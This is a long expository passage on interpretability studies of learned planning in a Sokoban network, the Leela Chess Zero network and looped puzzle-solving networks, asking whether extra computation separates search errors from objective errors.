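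Taufeeque and colleagues checked the third and fourth stages by interfering with them. In one level they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network planned a path straight through the wall. Over a larger set of levels, the same change stopped paths from fading in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. When they cut the connections through which two directions suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and connections.

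The account doesn't explain 21 channels or how the network switches between boxes. Sometimes a slight change in an obstacle's shape alters the plan for no reason the researchers could find.

It does explain the zig-zag failure. The numbers in the path channels shrink as a path gets longer. Paths were short on the 10×10 boards used in training, but in a large zig-zag level the path fades before its two ends meet. More thinking steps don't change the fading, but multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25. So the network was failing to find the path, and anyone relying on a budget test would have mistaken this for an objective error because adding steps didn't fix it.

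### Why the shorter path usually wins

Each move carries a 0.1-point penalty, so a network that scored its plans by expected reward would score longer paths lower. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such reduction in the path channels. The network still usually takes the shorter path, because paths grow only a few squares at a time and the shorter one tends to connect a box to its target first. Once connected, that path becomes stronger and suppresses the competing paths.

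To test this explanation, they built a level with a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right. They gave the longer route a head start by writing both routes, nearly finished, into the memory before the network began.

| Squares missing from the 13-square path | Squares missing from the 7-square path | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

With two squares missing from each, both paths reached the target, but straight-line extension made the longer one arrive with higher numbers, and the network chose it. With a third square missing, the network chose the shorter one. A stored preference for short paths would have favoured the shorter, 7-square path both times. The experiment used one purpose-built level and an artificial starting memory, so it doesn't show how often timing determines the choice of path in ordinary play. But the result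 is what we would expect from how the weights extend paths.

The network appears to have information about path length. Besides choosing moves, it predicts future reward, because the training method needs that prediction. Taufeeque and colleagues think it makes the prediction by counting the active squares in the path channels. On their account, though, the choice between paths depends on which one connects first.

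Suppose both routes are open, but the shorter one leaves another box stuck, so the longer one is better. The network still takes the shorter one. It may have searched too briefly to finish planning the longer route, or it may prefer short paths. A budget test would add thinking steps to find out which.

The extra steps probably wouldn't change the network's choice. The shorter path still connects first and is already suppressing the longer one when the added steps begin, so they give the shorter path more time to establish itself. The tester would see the same choice and conclude that the network prefers short paths. But the larger search may never have reached the longer path, because the suppression can prevent that path from being completed.

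DRC(3,3) grows paths and settles on the first one to connect, so path growth acts as both a length penalty and a time limit. This makes it hard to separate a search that stops too early from a preference for short paths that connect quickly, because both descriptions predict the same choice for any number of thinking steps.

Extra thinking steps can still change the network's choice when the first path runs into an obstacle, since the negative numbers may then erase that path and make room for another. Adding steps is least informative when two routes are open and the network takes the shorter one. The head-start experiment was informative in that case because it changed when each path would connect without changing the paths' lengths.

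### Whether this counts as search

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They conclude, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not do this. They had seen the network replace one plan with another, but had not found several plans present at once or any mechanism for comparing them. They trained a probe to find the value of each plan but could not detect any. The lack of correlation with A* also counted against search, although they allowed that the network might be searching with a different heuristic.

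The 2025 paper, which shares several authors with the earlier one, calls the same network a mesa-optimizer, a term that implies an explicit internal objective as well as search. By then the researchers had watched two routes grow at the same time and had found the connections through which one suppresses the other. They interpret the numbers in the path channels as something like a value function, an estimate of how good each move is in a given position. Targets raise the numbers, obstacles lower them, both effects spread along a path, and the network chooses the move with the highest number. These values differ from the reward used in training because they leave out the penalty for each step. In their slides about the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are a little more cautious and write that they found "sort of a value function".

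The new evidence answers part of the earlier objection. DRC(3,3) builds competing alternatives and abandons those that fail, which is enough for learned search in the broad sense. It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective, because the competition takes place separately on each square and the researchers have not identified any number that rates a complete plan. Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on whether the strengths of the alternatives on each square count as an internal objective function, and the 2025 paper seems to stretch the term somewhat by counting them.

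The way the strengths change as the network runs matters more for the budget test. A path's strength rises when the path connects and falls when a rival suppresses it or it hits a wall. The strength therefore depends on how far the search has got as well as how good the path looks. Extra thinking steps change the strengths along with the amount of search, even though the weights stay the same.

### Thinker, a planner with an explicit budget

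In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) trained a Sokoban player with a proper budget setting. Before each real move, the player makes K − 1 trial moves in a world model, a separate network that predicts the next board and the reward. It chooses the trial moves and can return to the current position to try another line of play. Each line can be at most five moves deep. The player has no preprogrammed search strategy, so it has to learn how to use the trial moves.

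A player trained at K = 20 was tested at other values of K without retraining. Planning substantially increased the share of levels solved, even at the end of training. Separate players were also trained at K = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and K = 10 was enough for the best performance.

In Thinker, unlike in DRC(3,3), a tester can see which plans the player tried. Each plan has a score that combines the predicted rewards along the way with the estimated value of the final position, with later amounts counting for less. If the player misses a good plan, the tester can check whether it never tried that plan or tried it and gave it a low score.

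Changing K also changes what some of the player's inputs mean. The player receives its current position within the K steps, along with visit counts divided by K, so one trained at K = 20 may have learned to explore early and settle on a move near the twentieth step. Extra trial moves cannot extend a line past the five-move limit. Chung and colleagues also observed that the player takes into account how often it has visited each option, not only which line has the highest score.

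## A chess network: reading its chosen move layer by layer

Unlike the Sokoban network, an ordinary transformer can't run for longer, because each layer has its own weights. Its number of layers is the closest thing it has to a search budget, and an experimenter can lower that number by reading an answer from an earlier layer. Researchers have done this in detail with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine.

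Leela combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. The network takes in a chess position and has two main outputs. Its policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and its value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The network can also play without the search by making the move its policy head rates highest. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, rated a Leela network at 2292 Elo when it played this way and at 2858 with 400 search simulations per move. (On the Elo scale, a player who is 200 points stronger can expect about three quarters of the points.)

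The chess network has 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has an attention part, which passes information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which works on each square separately. The policy head scores a move using the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

### Look-ahead in a single pass

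Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network represents its own future moves, although nobody programmed it to look ahead. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, so simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough. Each puzzle has a single winning line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. In one puzzle, the player gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and the player's rook gives checkmate on h4.

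The researchers changed one detail of each board, such as the position of a single piece, and kept changes that affected the strong network's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the altered board. If the output changed, that square held information the network needed. The square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. Replacing its numbers about two-thirds of the way through the network lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

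Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, L12H12, that often passes information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. A single number controls how much of this information passes. Setting it to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than erasing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. A probe could predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

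Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to longer lines. The network held some information about the fifth move and a little about the seventh. Cruz also tested positions with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it evaluates more than one continuation. The mechanism varied with the type of position, and L12H12 mattered most where the line ended in checkmate. Cruz cautions that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. But they support learned search in the broad sense, since the network represents alternative lines and their later moves affect its choice.

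### Taking a move from every layer

To find out which move the network favours partway through, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted a technique called the logit lens. It sends a network's intermediate numbers to the output part, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add. To read a move after layer 8, for example, they:

1. run layers 1 to 8 as usual;
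2. set the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts in layers 9 to 15 to zero;
3. keep the steps in those layers that rescale the numbers, because the policy head expects rescaled numbers;
4. pass the result for all 64 squares to the policy head.

They also removed some constant offsets in the later layers, but keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The method needs no further training. Some other versions of the lens train an adapter for each layer to reproduce the network's final answer, which would tend to hide disagreements between intermediate layers and the output.

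Sandmann and colleagues then had the 15 readings, together with one taken before the first layer, play a chess tournament against one another.

| Layers used | Elo |
|---|---|
| 0 | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1117 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| 15 | 2268 |

The rating rises quickly over the first six layers, gains only 89 points over the next five, and then climbs by almost 1,200 over the last four. The pattern was similar when the researchers used the moves read from the layers to play against other programs on the website Lichess.

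Until the last few layers, a reading's ranking of the legal moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking, but its probabilities are about as concentrated on a few moves as they are at the end. The network therefore reorders the moves across layers rather than simply becoming more certain, and some of the moves ranked highly in earlier layers but not at the end are correct.

### Forgotten puzzles

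Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not at the output. In one example, capturing on f1 with the queen forces checkmate in two moves, and every other move loses. The network's output instead ranks withdrawing the queen to c8 first.

| Layers used | Probability of the winning capture | Probability of the queen's retreat |
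|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| 13 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 14 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 15 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The first row shows why an early correct answer doesn't prove that the network has worked out the solution. One layer is hardly enough to find a forced checkmate, and nearly all the remaining probability at that point goes to three other queen captures. Early layers favor captures in general, and here one of them happens to win.

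The researchers therefore chose puzzles in which look-ahead was more likely to be involved. They applied Jenner and colleagues' difficulty filters and added a check that the network knows how to continue: once the correct first move is on the board, it must give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. These filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, so forgetting is fairly common among hard puzzles.

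In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning the player's material falls below its starting level at some point. Most of the correct moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. In an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones involved a sacrifice, so the strict filters don't explain the whole pattern.

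Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments to see whether the mechanism had broken down. The landing square of the third move again had an outsized effect on the correct move's probability. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, though probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten set. In the queen example, setting the one number in L12H12 to zero reduced the winning capture's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the 5.8% depended largely on look-ahead.

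To test whether look-ahead had produced the earlier correct answers, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which it was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 14. Blocking the L12H12 connection displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also blocking a similar connection in another head raised this to 44.4%. Blocking the strongest other connection in each head displaced it in only 7.5%. They treat these figures as lower bounds because the information may travel by other routes. The results show that look-ahead was necessary for many of the abandoned solutions, but they do not establish the paper's claim that "the model computes the correct tactical solution" for the whole set, because some of the correct answers may have come from a bias toward captures.

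### A late preference for safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the final layer's attention part and loses first place only in that layer's feed-forward part.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe moves. To measure it, they borrowed formulas from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish that score features of a position such as king safety. If c is one of these features, s the current position, sₘ the position after move m, and πₗ(m) the probability that the reading after layer l gives to m, the preference for c at that layer is

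Δcₗ = Σₘ πₗ(m) [c(sₘ) − c(s)]

This is the average change in the feature over moves drawn from the layer's probabilities. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, early and middle layers tended to favour threats against the opponent and attacks on the opposing king. Late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers counteracted it. They calculated which change to the network's internal numbers would make the final policy less sensitive to the opponent's threats, and added it to every square after layer 14. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose the adjustment. On the set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random adjustments helped much less.

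This is good evidence that the balance between safety and attack affects the outcome, but it doesn't show that the adjustment simply uncovers a solution the network already had. With the adjustment, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles for which no layer had given the right answer. Puzzles tend to reward attacking moves, so a more aggressive network should do better on them whether or not it had found the solution earlier. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their adjustment merely promotes captures, checks and sacrifices. Features more closely tied to those moves did tend to work better, but the adjustment for the opponent's threats worked better than that tendency predicts.

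### Adding a search from outside

Leela's tree search runs outside the network, so its budget can be varied on the same puzzles. The policy head learned from this same search. Leela played games against itself, searched each position, and recorded the share of search visits that went to each move. Training then adjusted the policy head to match those shares.

At each position in its tree, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

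Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Here P(a) is the policy head's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of visits the move has had, and N is the total for all moves in that position. Q(a) averages the value head's assessments of the positions reached through the move, except that the search scores finished games exactly. The factor c sets how strongly the search explores. The search takes longer to start visiting a move with a low P, but as visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. When the search ends, the engine plays the most visited move.

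Sandmann and colleagues ran the training version of this search on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the most visits of any move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the policy head would have learned from targets that strongly favoured the solution.

They then ran the engine with its normal playing settings at several search budgets, measured in nodes (positions in the search tree). In a second version of the engine, the search took its move probabilities from layer 14 instead of layer 15, while the value head still used the whole network.

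| Nodes | Forgotten puzzles solved, policy from layer 15 | Forgotten puzzles solved, policy from layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The engine scores 0% with one node because it then plays the policy head's top move, and the researchers chose puzzles where that move is wrong. Searching eight nodes corrects more than half of these mistakes, and searching 2,048 corrects nearly all of them. Taking the policy from layer 14 helps most when the budget is small, because it gives the search a better initial guide to which moves to explore.

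For the engine as a whole, these mistakes are search errors. The network's weights are fixed, so the value head gives a position the same score whatever the search budget. With more nodes, the search reaches the positions after the sacrifice and scores them as good. The training version of the search missed the solution in 49 puzzles, although Stockfish confirms that the solution wins in all of them. In most of these puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move as losing, so the error is in the scoring.

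The result is less direct for the network alone. Each new position in the tree gets its own pass through all 15 layers, so the search isn't a longer version of any look-ahead within one pass. In the starting positions of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives an average win probability of 21.6% and an average loss probability of 36.3%. After the correct move, it gives the player who made it an average win probability of 75.6%. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's chosen move. The network can therefore usually identify the better position when given it as a new input, even though it fails to choose the move that leads there.

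The external test rules out the explanation that Leela's training search would itself have favoured the safe moves. It also shows that the value head's assessments are usually good enough to find the solution. It cannot show whether, within a single pass, the policy computes the solution but gives it too little weight, or never fully computes it.

### Why stopping early isn't searching less

In the queen example, the network favours the winning capture after 13 layers and a losing retreat after 15. As with wide beams in machine translation, more computation has made the output worse. A tester who had only the readings by layer might conclude that the last two layers searched further and revealed a preference for retreating.

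Leela's later layers change the numbers from which the policy head calculates a move's score, which a wider beam would not do. Reading the network at an earlier layer therefore changes the scoring as well as the amount of computation.

Different layers also do different jobs. In Jenner and colleagues' experiments, the third move's landing square matters most in the middle of the network, and the first move's landing square becomes most important after head L12H12 has passed information between them. If the network is stopped before that head, it may represent a future move that cannot influence its choice. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable progression in BT4, another Leela network. The information that affects a move's probability starts out spread over the board and gradually collects on the squares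 where the move begins and ends, which the policy head uses.

The policy head was trained only on the output of layer 15. If it produces a poor move from layer 8's output, the network may not have computed a better move by that layer, or it may have computed one in a form the policy head can't decode. Low ratings in the middle layers are therefore weak evidence that little useful computation has taken place.

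The final layer improves play overall, although it makes play worse in the forgotten puzzles. Removing it lowers the network's rating by almost 600 Elo points. On the puzzles the full network solves, the move read after layer 14 is correct only 76.7% of the time. It is therefore also misleading to treat the last layer as a safety filter on top of a finished search.

### Is the preference for safety an error?

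Sandmann and colleagues conclude that forgotten puzzles are failures of the network rather than of its training objective, which was to match the search's visits. The search results support this conclusion, since matching the visits would have meant playing the sacrifice. But the network could still have learned a preference for safety that the training objective would have penalised in these positions, as the maze agent may have learned a preference for red objects.

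Still, there is a good case for calling it an error. The network's own value head usually rates the result of the correct move higher. Also, 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. Even a player who wanted safety for its own sake would have no reason to refuse a forced checkmate, since it ends every threat. The network seems to penalise the sacrifice for looking dangerous without giving enough weight to what follows.

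Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network they studied, BT4, gives this move a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's pawn from g2, which has no apparent bearing on the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but suppressing the internal feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. They attribute the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence. An immediate checkmate needs no long search, so too little look-ahead probably doesn't explain the mistake. This is a single position in a different network, and it doesn't show how often such mistakes occur.

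Several findings support treating safety as part of what the network pursues. The shift towards safe moves appears across thousands of normal game positions as well as in puzzles. In over 92% of solved puzzles, the final layer matches the search's visits more closely than layer 14 does. Giving safety less weight also made the network fail some puzzles it had solved. Sandmann and colleagues think the forgotten positions most likely never occurred in training, and a puzzle collection contains far more winning sacrifices than normal games do. A general caution about sacrifices would usually have helped the network predict the search's choice, so training would have favoured it.

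These arguments are compatible if safety is a shortcut the network learned for choosing good moves. Such a shortcut is part of the network's scoring, because it helps determine which move ranks first. When it ranks a safe move above a winning sacrifice, the network makes an objective error in the broad sense used here. The evidence suggests that the network applies a usually helpful rule too strongly in unusual positions, not that it prioritizes safety over winning. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't traced how the network implements the rule, so they can't say exactly where it interacts with the look-ahead.

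### Shallower and deeper networks

Another way to vary the number of layers is to train a separate network at each depth, so that the policy head is only applied to the final layer's output. Ruoss and colleagues did this with transformers trained to predict how Stockfish would rate each move. They adjusted the layer widths so that every network had the same number of weights, about 9 million.

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
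|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Depth seems to help up to a point, but not steadily. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, and going from 16 to 32 layers brought no improvement. The deeper networks also had narrower layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth even on playing ability.

Eight layers can be nearly as good as 16 when training prepares all eight to produce an answer. Leela's network, by contrast, plays at only 1028 Elo when read after eight layers, more than 1,200 points below its full strength. The two results come from different training methods and measures, so they aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that Leela's early readings are poor partly because its first eight layers learned to prepare work for the next seven.

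A Leela network trained with eight layers could use its depth properly, but its new weights might also balance safety and attack differently, so its choices wouldn't establish why the 15-layer network forgets a solution. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten solutions in both 10-layer and 15-layer Leela networks, so the pattern isn't peculiar to one network. They tested its causes only in the 15-layer network.

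## Networks that repeat one block: running longer than in training

Like the Sokoban network, looped networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly with the same weights. An experimenter can run more of these repetitions, called loops, than the network had in training. Nobody has an independent record of what the Sokoban network's memory should hold after each thinking step. Smaller networks that solve simpler puzzles are easier to check, because the experimenter knows the correct answer and can make the puzzles as large as needed.

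### Larger puzzles and overthinking

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on small puzzles and tested them on larger ones. Networks trained to mark the path through 9×9 mazes in 20 loops solved about half of the 13×13 mazes in 20 loops and more than 70% in 25. In a budget test, the mazes solved only with extra loops would count as search errors. In another task, prefix sums, the network reads a string of bits and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. Extra loops also helped with longer bit strings and, slightly, with harder chess puzzles.

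There were also signs that extra loops could do harm. In one maze, a network marked the correct path after seven loops and kept it for an eighth, but had a few pixels wrong after the ninth. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, named this problem overthinking and found that accuracy could collapse entirely after many loops. The earlier networks compute

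f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x)))

where p turns the puzzle x into internal numbers, r is the repeated block, m is the number of loops and h is the readout. The puzzle enters only once, through p. If each loop distorts the internal numbers a little, the network can eventually lose track of the puzzle it is solving.

Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, recall, feeds the original puzzle back into the block on every loop. The second, progressive training, runs the network for a random number of loops, then trains it to reach the solution from there in another random number of loops. Progressive training discourages the network from learning steps that work only at a particular loop. All the networks below trained on 32-bit strings or 9×9 mazes, with at most 30 loops. The figures are average accuracies at whichever number of loops worked best.

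| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% | 0% |
| Progressive training only | 11.3% | 0% |
| Recall only | 96.2% | 82.7% |
| Both | 97.1% | 97.3% |

The networks with both changes needed nearly 1,000 loops to reach their best accuracy on the large mazes, and it stayed flat afterward. In chess, networks that lacked either change lost accuracy after about 70 loops.

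In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues ran networks on maze B for 50 loops, then switched them to maze A while keeping the internal numbers from maze B. Networks with recall then solved maze A at least 97% of the time, while networks without recall never did, because nothing in their later loops depended on maze A. Adding loops to a network without recall therefore fails a basic condition of the budget test, because the later loops may no longer be working on the same problem.

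### Reaching the same end state from different starts

Even with recall, a network's final state could depend on its starting state as well as the puzzle. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a network path independent if it settles into the same long-run behavior from any starting state. They illustrate this with two simple rules. Repeatedly replacing x with x + 1 gives a result that depends on the starting value and the number of repetitions. Repeatedly replacing x with (x + 1)/2 brings x ever closer to 1 from any starting value.

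To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues ran a network on a puzzle twice, once from its usual starting state and once from the state it had reached on a different puzzle. They then scored how closely the directions of the two final states matched, with 1 meaning identical. On 13×13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, while one that scored 0.32 solved 87%. When the researchers searched for starting states that would cause errors, the low-scoring network's accuracy fell to zero, while the high-scoring network's stayed at 100%.

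Training can encourage path independence. Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with random starting states or random numbers of loops, and each change raised the path-independence score and the accuracy on longer strings. Penalizing path independence lowered both. So path independence itself probably helps a network use extra loops, and isn't merely a side effect of good training.

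Checking path independence before a budget test is useful because it shows whether added loops lead toward a result that depends only on the puzzle, though that result can still be wrong.

### Wrong paths that more loops don't correct

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested a maze network from Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net, on unfamiliar kinds of maze. With 3,000 loops, it solved every test maze up to 99×99, although it had trained only on 9×9 mazes. On most mazes, its internal state ended up alternating between two points instead of settling at one, and the readout translated both into the correct path. So a tester can't assume that a network is still working on a problem just because its internal state is still changing.

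The training mazes had no circular routes, so each had only one path from start to finish. When Knutson and colleagues added circular routes, accuracy dropped sharply, and running the network for more than 30 loops didn't help. A simple way to solve a maze is to block off dead ends repeatedly until only the path remains. This works on mazes without circular routes, but a circular route has no dead end, so the method leaves it in the answer. DT-Net's output matched this method's output on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including mazes where the method gives a wrong answer.

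Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Filling dead ends and finding the shortest path gave identical answers on the training mazes, like the two goals in the red-door example. A budget test would classify the failures as objective errors. That label is reasonable, because the network seems to complete a procedure that is wrong for these mazes. But dead-end filling doesn't score paths against each other, so the failures may not come from a ranking that puts the wrong path first.

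More loops also failed to help after a second change to the mazes, but for a different reason. In training, the starting square was always at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starting squares with several exits, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Dead-end filling would have solved these mazes, so the network wasn't faithfully following that method. The researchers found no clear pattern in the errors, some of which affected only one or two pixels. These errors look more like a breakdown on unfamiliar input than the result of a different goal.

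### A task with a known answer at every step

The maze experiments show whether the final path is right, but not what the network should have worked out along the way. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, chose a task that supplies this information. They trained transformers to simulate Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has a fixed set of states and reads one input symbol at a time. Its current state and the input together determine its next state and an output symbol. Here is a machine with three states:

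| Current state | On input 0 | On input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | go to B, output 1 | go to C, output 0 |
| B | go to A, output 0 | go to C, output 1 |
| C | stay in C, output 1 | go to A, output 0 |

Suppose that it starts in A and reads 0, 1, 1, 0:

1. In A, it reads 0, goes to B and outputs 1.
2. In B, it reads 1, goes to C and outputs 1.
3. In C, it reads 1, goes to A and outputs 0.
4. In A, it reads 0, goes to B and outputs 1.

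The machines in the experiment had four, six or eight states. Each example gave the network the starting state, the machine's full table of rules and up to 32 inputs. The network had to predict the state and output after each input, and an answer counted as correct only if both were right. Because the machines and their symbol names varied at random, the network had to apply the table it received.

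The network computes

X(r) = B(X(r−1) + E(x)), with X(0) = 0

Here E(x) is the encoded example, B is a block of two transformer layers, and X(r) holds the network's internal numbers after loop r. Adding E(x) on every loop has the same purpose as recall. Each input position has its own vector of 128 numbers, which a readout can turn into an answer after any loop. A position can use information from the rules and earlier inputs, but not later ones.

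In the main experiments, the number of training loops equalled the number of inputs. The networks learned to compute one step per loop, so the answer at position 1 appears at loop 1, the answer at position 2 at loop 2, and so on. For a problem with 32 inputs, the loop count is therefore a true budget up to loop 32, because stopping at loop 10 leaves the later steps undone.

### Computing an answer and keeping it

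Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of training the network. In every version, training checked answers only when the network stopped, never at the loops before that. The versions differed in which positions it checked and in when the network stopped:

- **Last position:** training checks only the answer after the final input.
- **All positions:** training checks the answer after every input.
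- **One random position:** training checks a single position, chosen at random for each example.
- **Random stopping:** training checks the last position, but half of the training signal comes from stopping at a random loop, up to eight loops after the number of inputs. The other half always comes from stopping eight loops after it.

They then ran the trained networks on problems with 32 inputs and read the answer at the last position after different numbers of loops. The figures are averages over three networks for each kind of training.

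| Training | Loop 32 | Loop 64 | Loop 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 100% | 22.3% | 22.1% |
| All positions | 100% | 94.3% | 82.2% |
| One random position | 100% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Random stopping | 100% | 97.9% | 86.3% |

The networks trained on the last position began to fail almost immediately, and their accuracy had already fallen to 60.8% at loop 33. Their training had never rewarded them for keeping an answer. A five-input problem runs for five loops, so it trains position 5 to be right at loop 5. In a longer problem, position 5 goes through the same computation because later inputs can't affect it, but training doesn't check its answer. If training instead checks a random position, it may check position 5 of a 32-input problem at loop 32, so the answer has to last 27 loops after it first appears. This requires no more checks per example than last-position training.

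Running for 64 loops does not in itself reduce accuracy. At loop 64, the last-position networks answered 97.8% correctly on problems with 64 inputs, which are longer than any in training, but only 22.3% correctly on problems with 32 inputs. This is because the last answer first appears at loop 64 in the longer problems, while in the shorter ones it appears at loop 32 and has faded by loop 64.

Zhou and colleagues also adapted progressive training to these networks, with less success than Bansal and colleagues had with theirs. Two of the three networks scored no higher than 60% on 32-input problems at any number of loops, so they scored low at loop 64 because they failed to learn the task, rather than because they forgot it. The third reached 100% at loops 40 and 48, then fell to 26.6% by loop 96. The random-stopping networks in the table had the same stopping points, but training adjusted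 their whole computation, not just its later part. The comparison doesn't show that progressive training is bad in general, since the original version used a different kind of network.

### Swapping one position between two problems

An answer that fades quickly might have appeared in the readout by chance and played no role in the rest of the computation. Zhou and colleagues tested this by copying a single vector from one problem into another.

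For example, on the inputs 0, 1, 1, 0, the three-state machine above goes through states B, C, A and B. If the first input is 1 instead, it goes through C, A, C and C. Suppose the network runs on the original problem, but after loop 1 the experimenter replaces the vector at position 1 with the one from the problem that starts with 1. If the network computes from that vector, its next three answers should be A, C and C, even though the later inputs haven't changed.

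The actual test used 32-input problems and replaced a single vector, at position 8 after loop 8. Zhou and colleagues prepared 237 pairs of problems whose correct continuations differed, and tried them on ten networks trained on the last position. For every pair and every network, the replacement made the answers at positions 9 to 32 match the other problem's exactly, when each answer was read at the loop where it first appeared.

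This is strong evidence that these networks compute the intermediate answers correctly and use them. But the early answers have faded by loop 32, so reading all 32 positions together at that point almost never gives the full correct sequence. A test that used only this final reading would badly underestimate what the network had computed.

### Keeping an answer and reusing it

A network that has found an answer and can keep it might be able to stop updating that position safely. Zhou and colleagues tested this by freezing each position's vector at the loop where its answer first appears. The other positions kept updating and could still read the frozen ones.

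Accuracy at the last position fell even in networks that keep their answers well, from 100% to 4.1% in those trained on one random position and to 6.3% in those trained with random stopping. The answers were right when the freezing began. When the researchers instead stored each answer outside the network and let the vectors keep changing, almost all the stored answers were correct. Freezing each vector two loops later restored accuracy to 99.8% in the networks trained on one random position. Those trained with random stopping needed a delay of four loops.

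The first errors appear at position 3, where the network computes the answer in loop 3 using the vectors that loop 2 produced. Position 1 has its answer after loop 1 but normally receives another update in loop 2. Freezing position 1 after loop 1 removes that update, and accuracy at position 3 falls to 68% in the networks trained on the last position. The errors then build up along the sequence. The missing update may prepare the answer for later steps, or it may carry information about order or timing, since the network receives no explicit position or loop numbers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

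A maze network released by Bansal and colleagues behaved similarly. It solved all 32 of the 9×9 test mazes at every loop from 25 to 120. When Zhou and colleagues froze each pixel at the loop where its answer last changed, the network solved none. It solved 28 when they froze each pixel two loops later, and all 32 when they waited four loops. This was a small check on one network, but it suggests that the delay isn't limited to Mealy machines.

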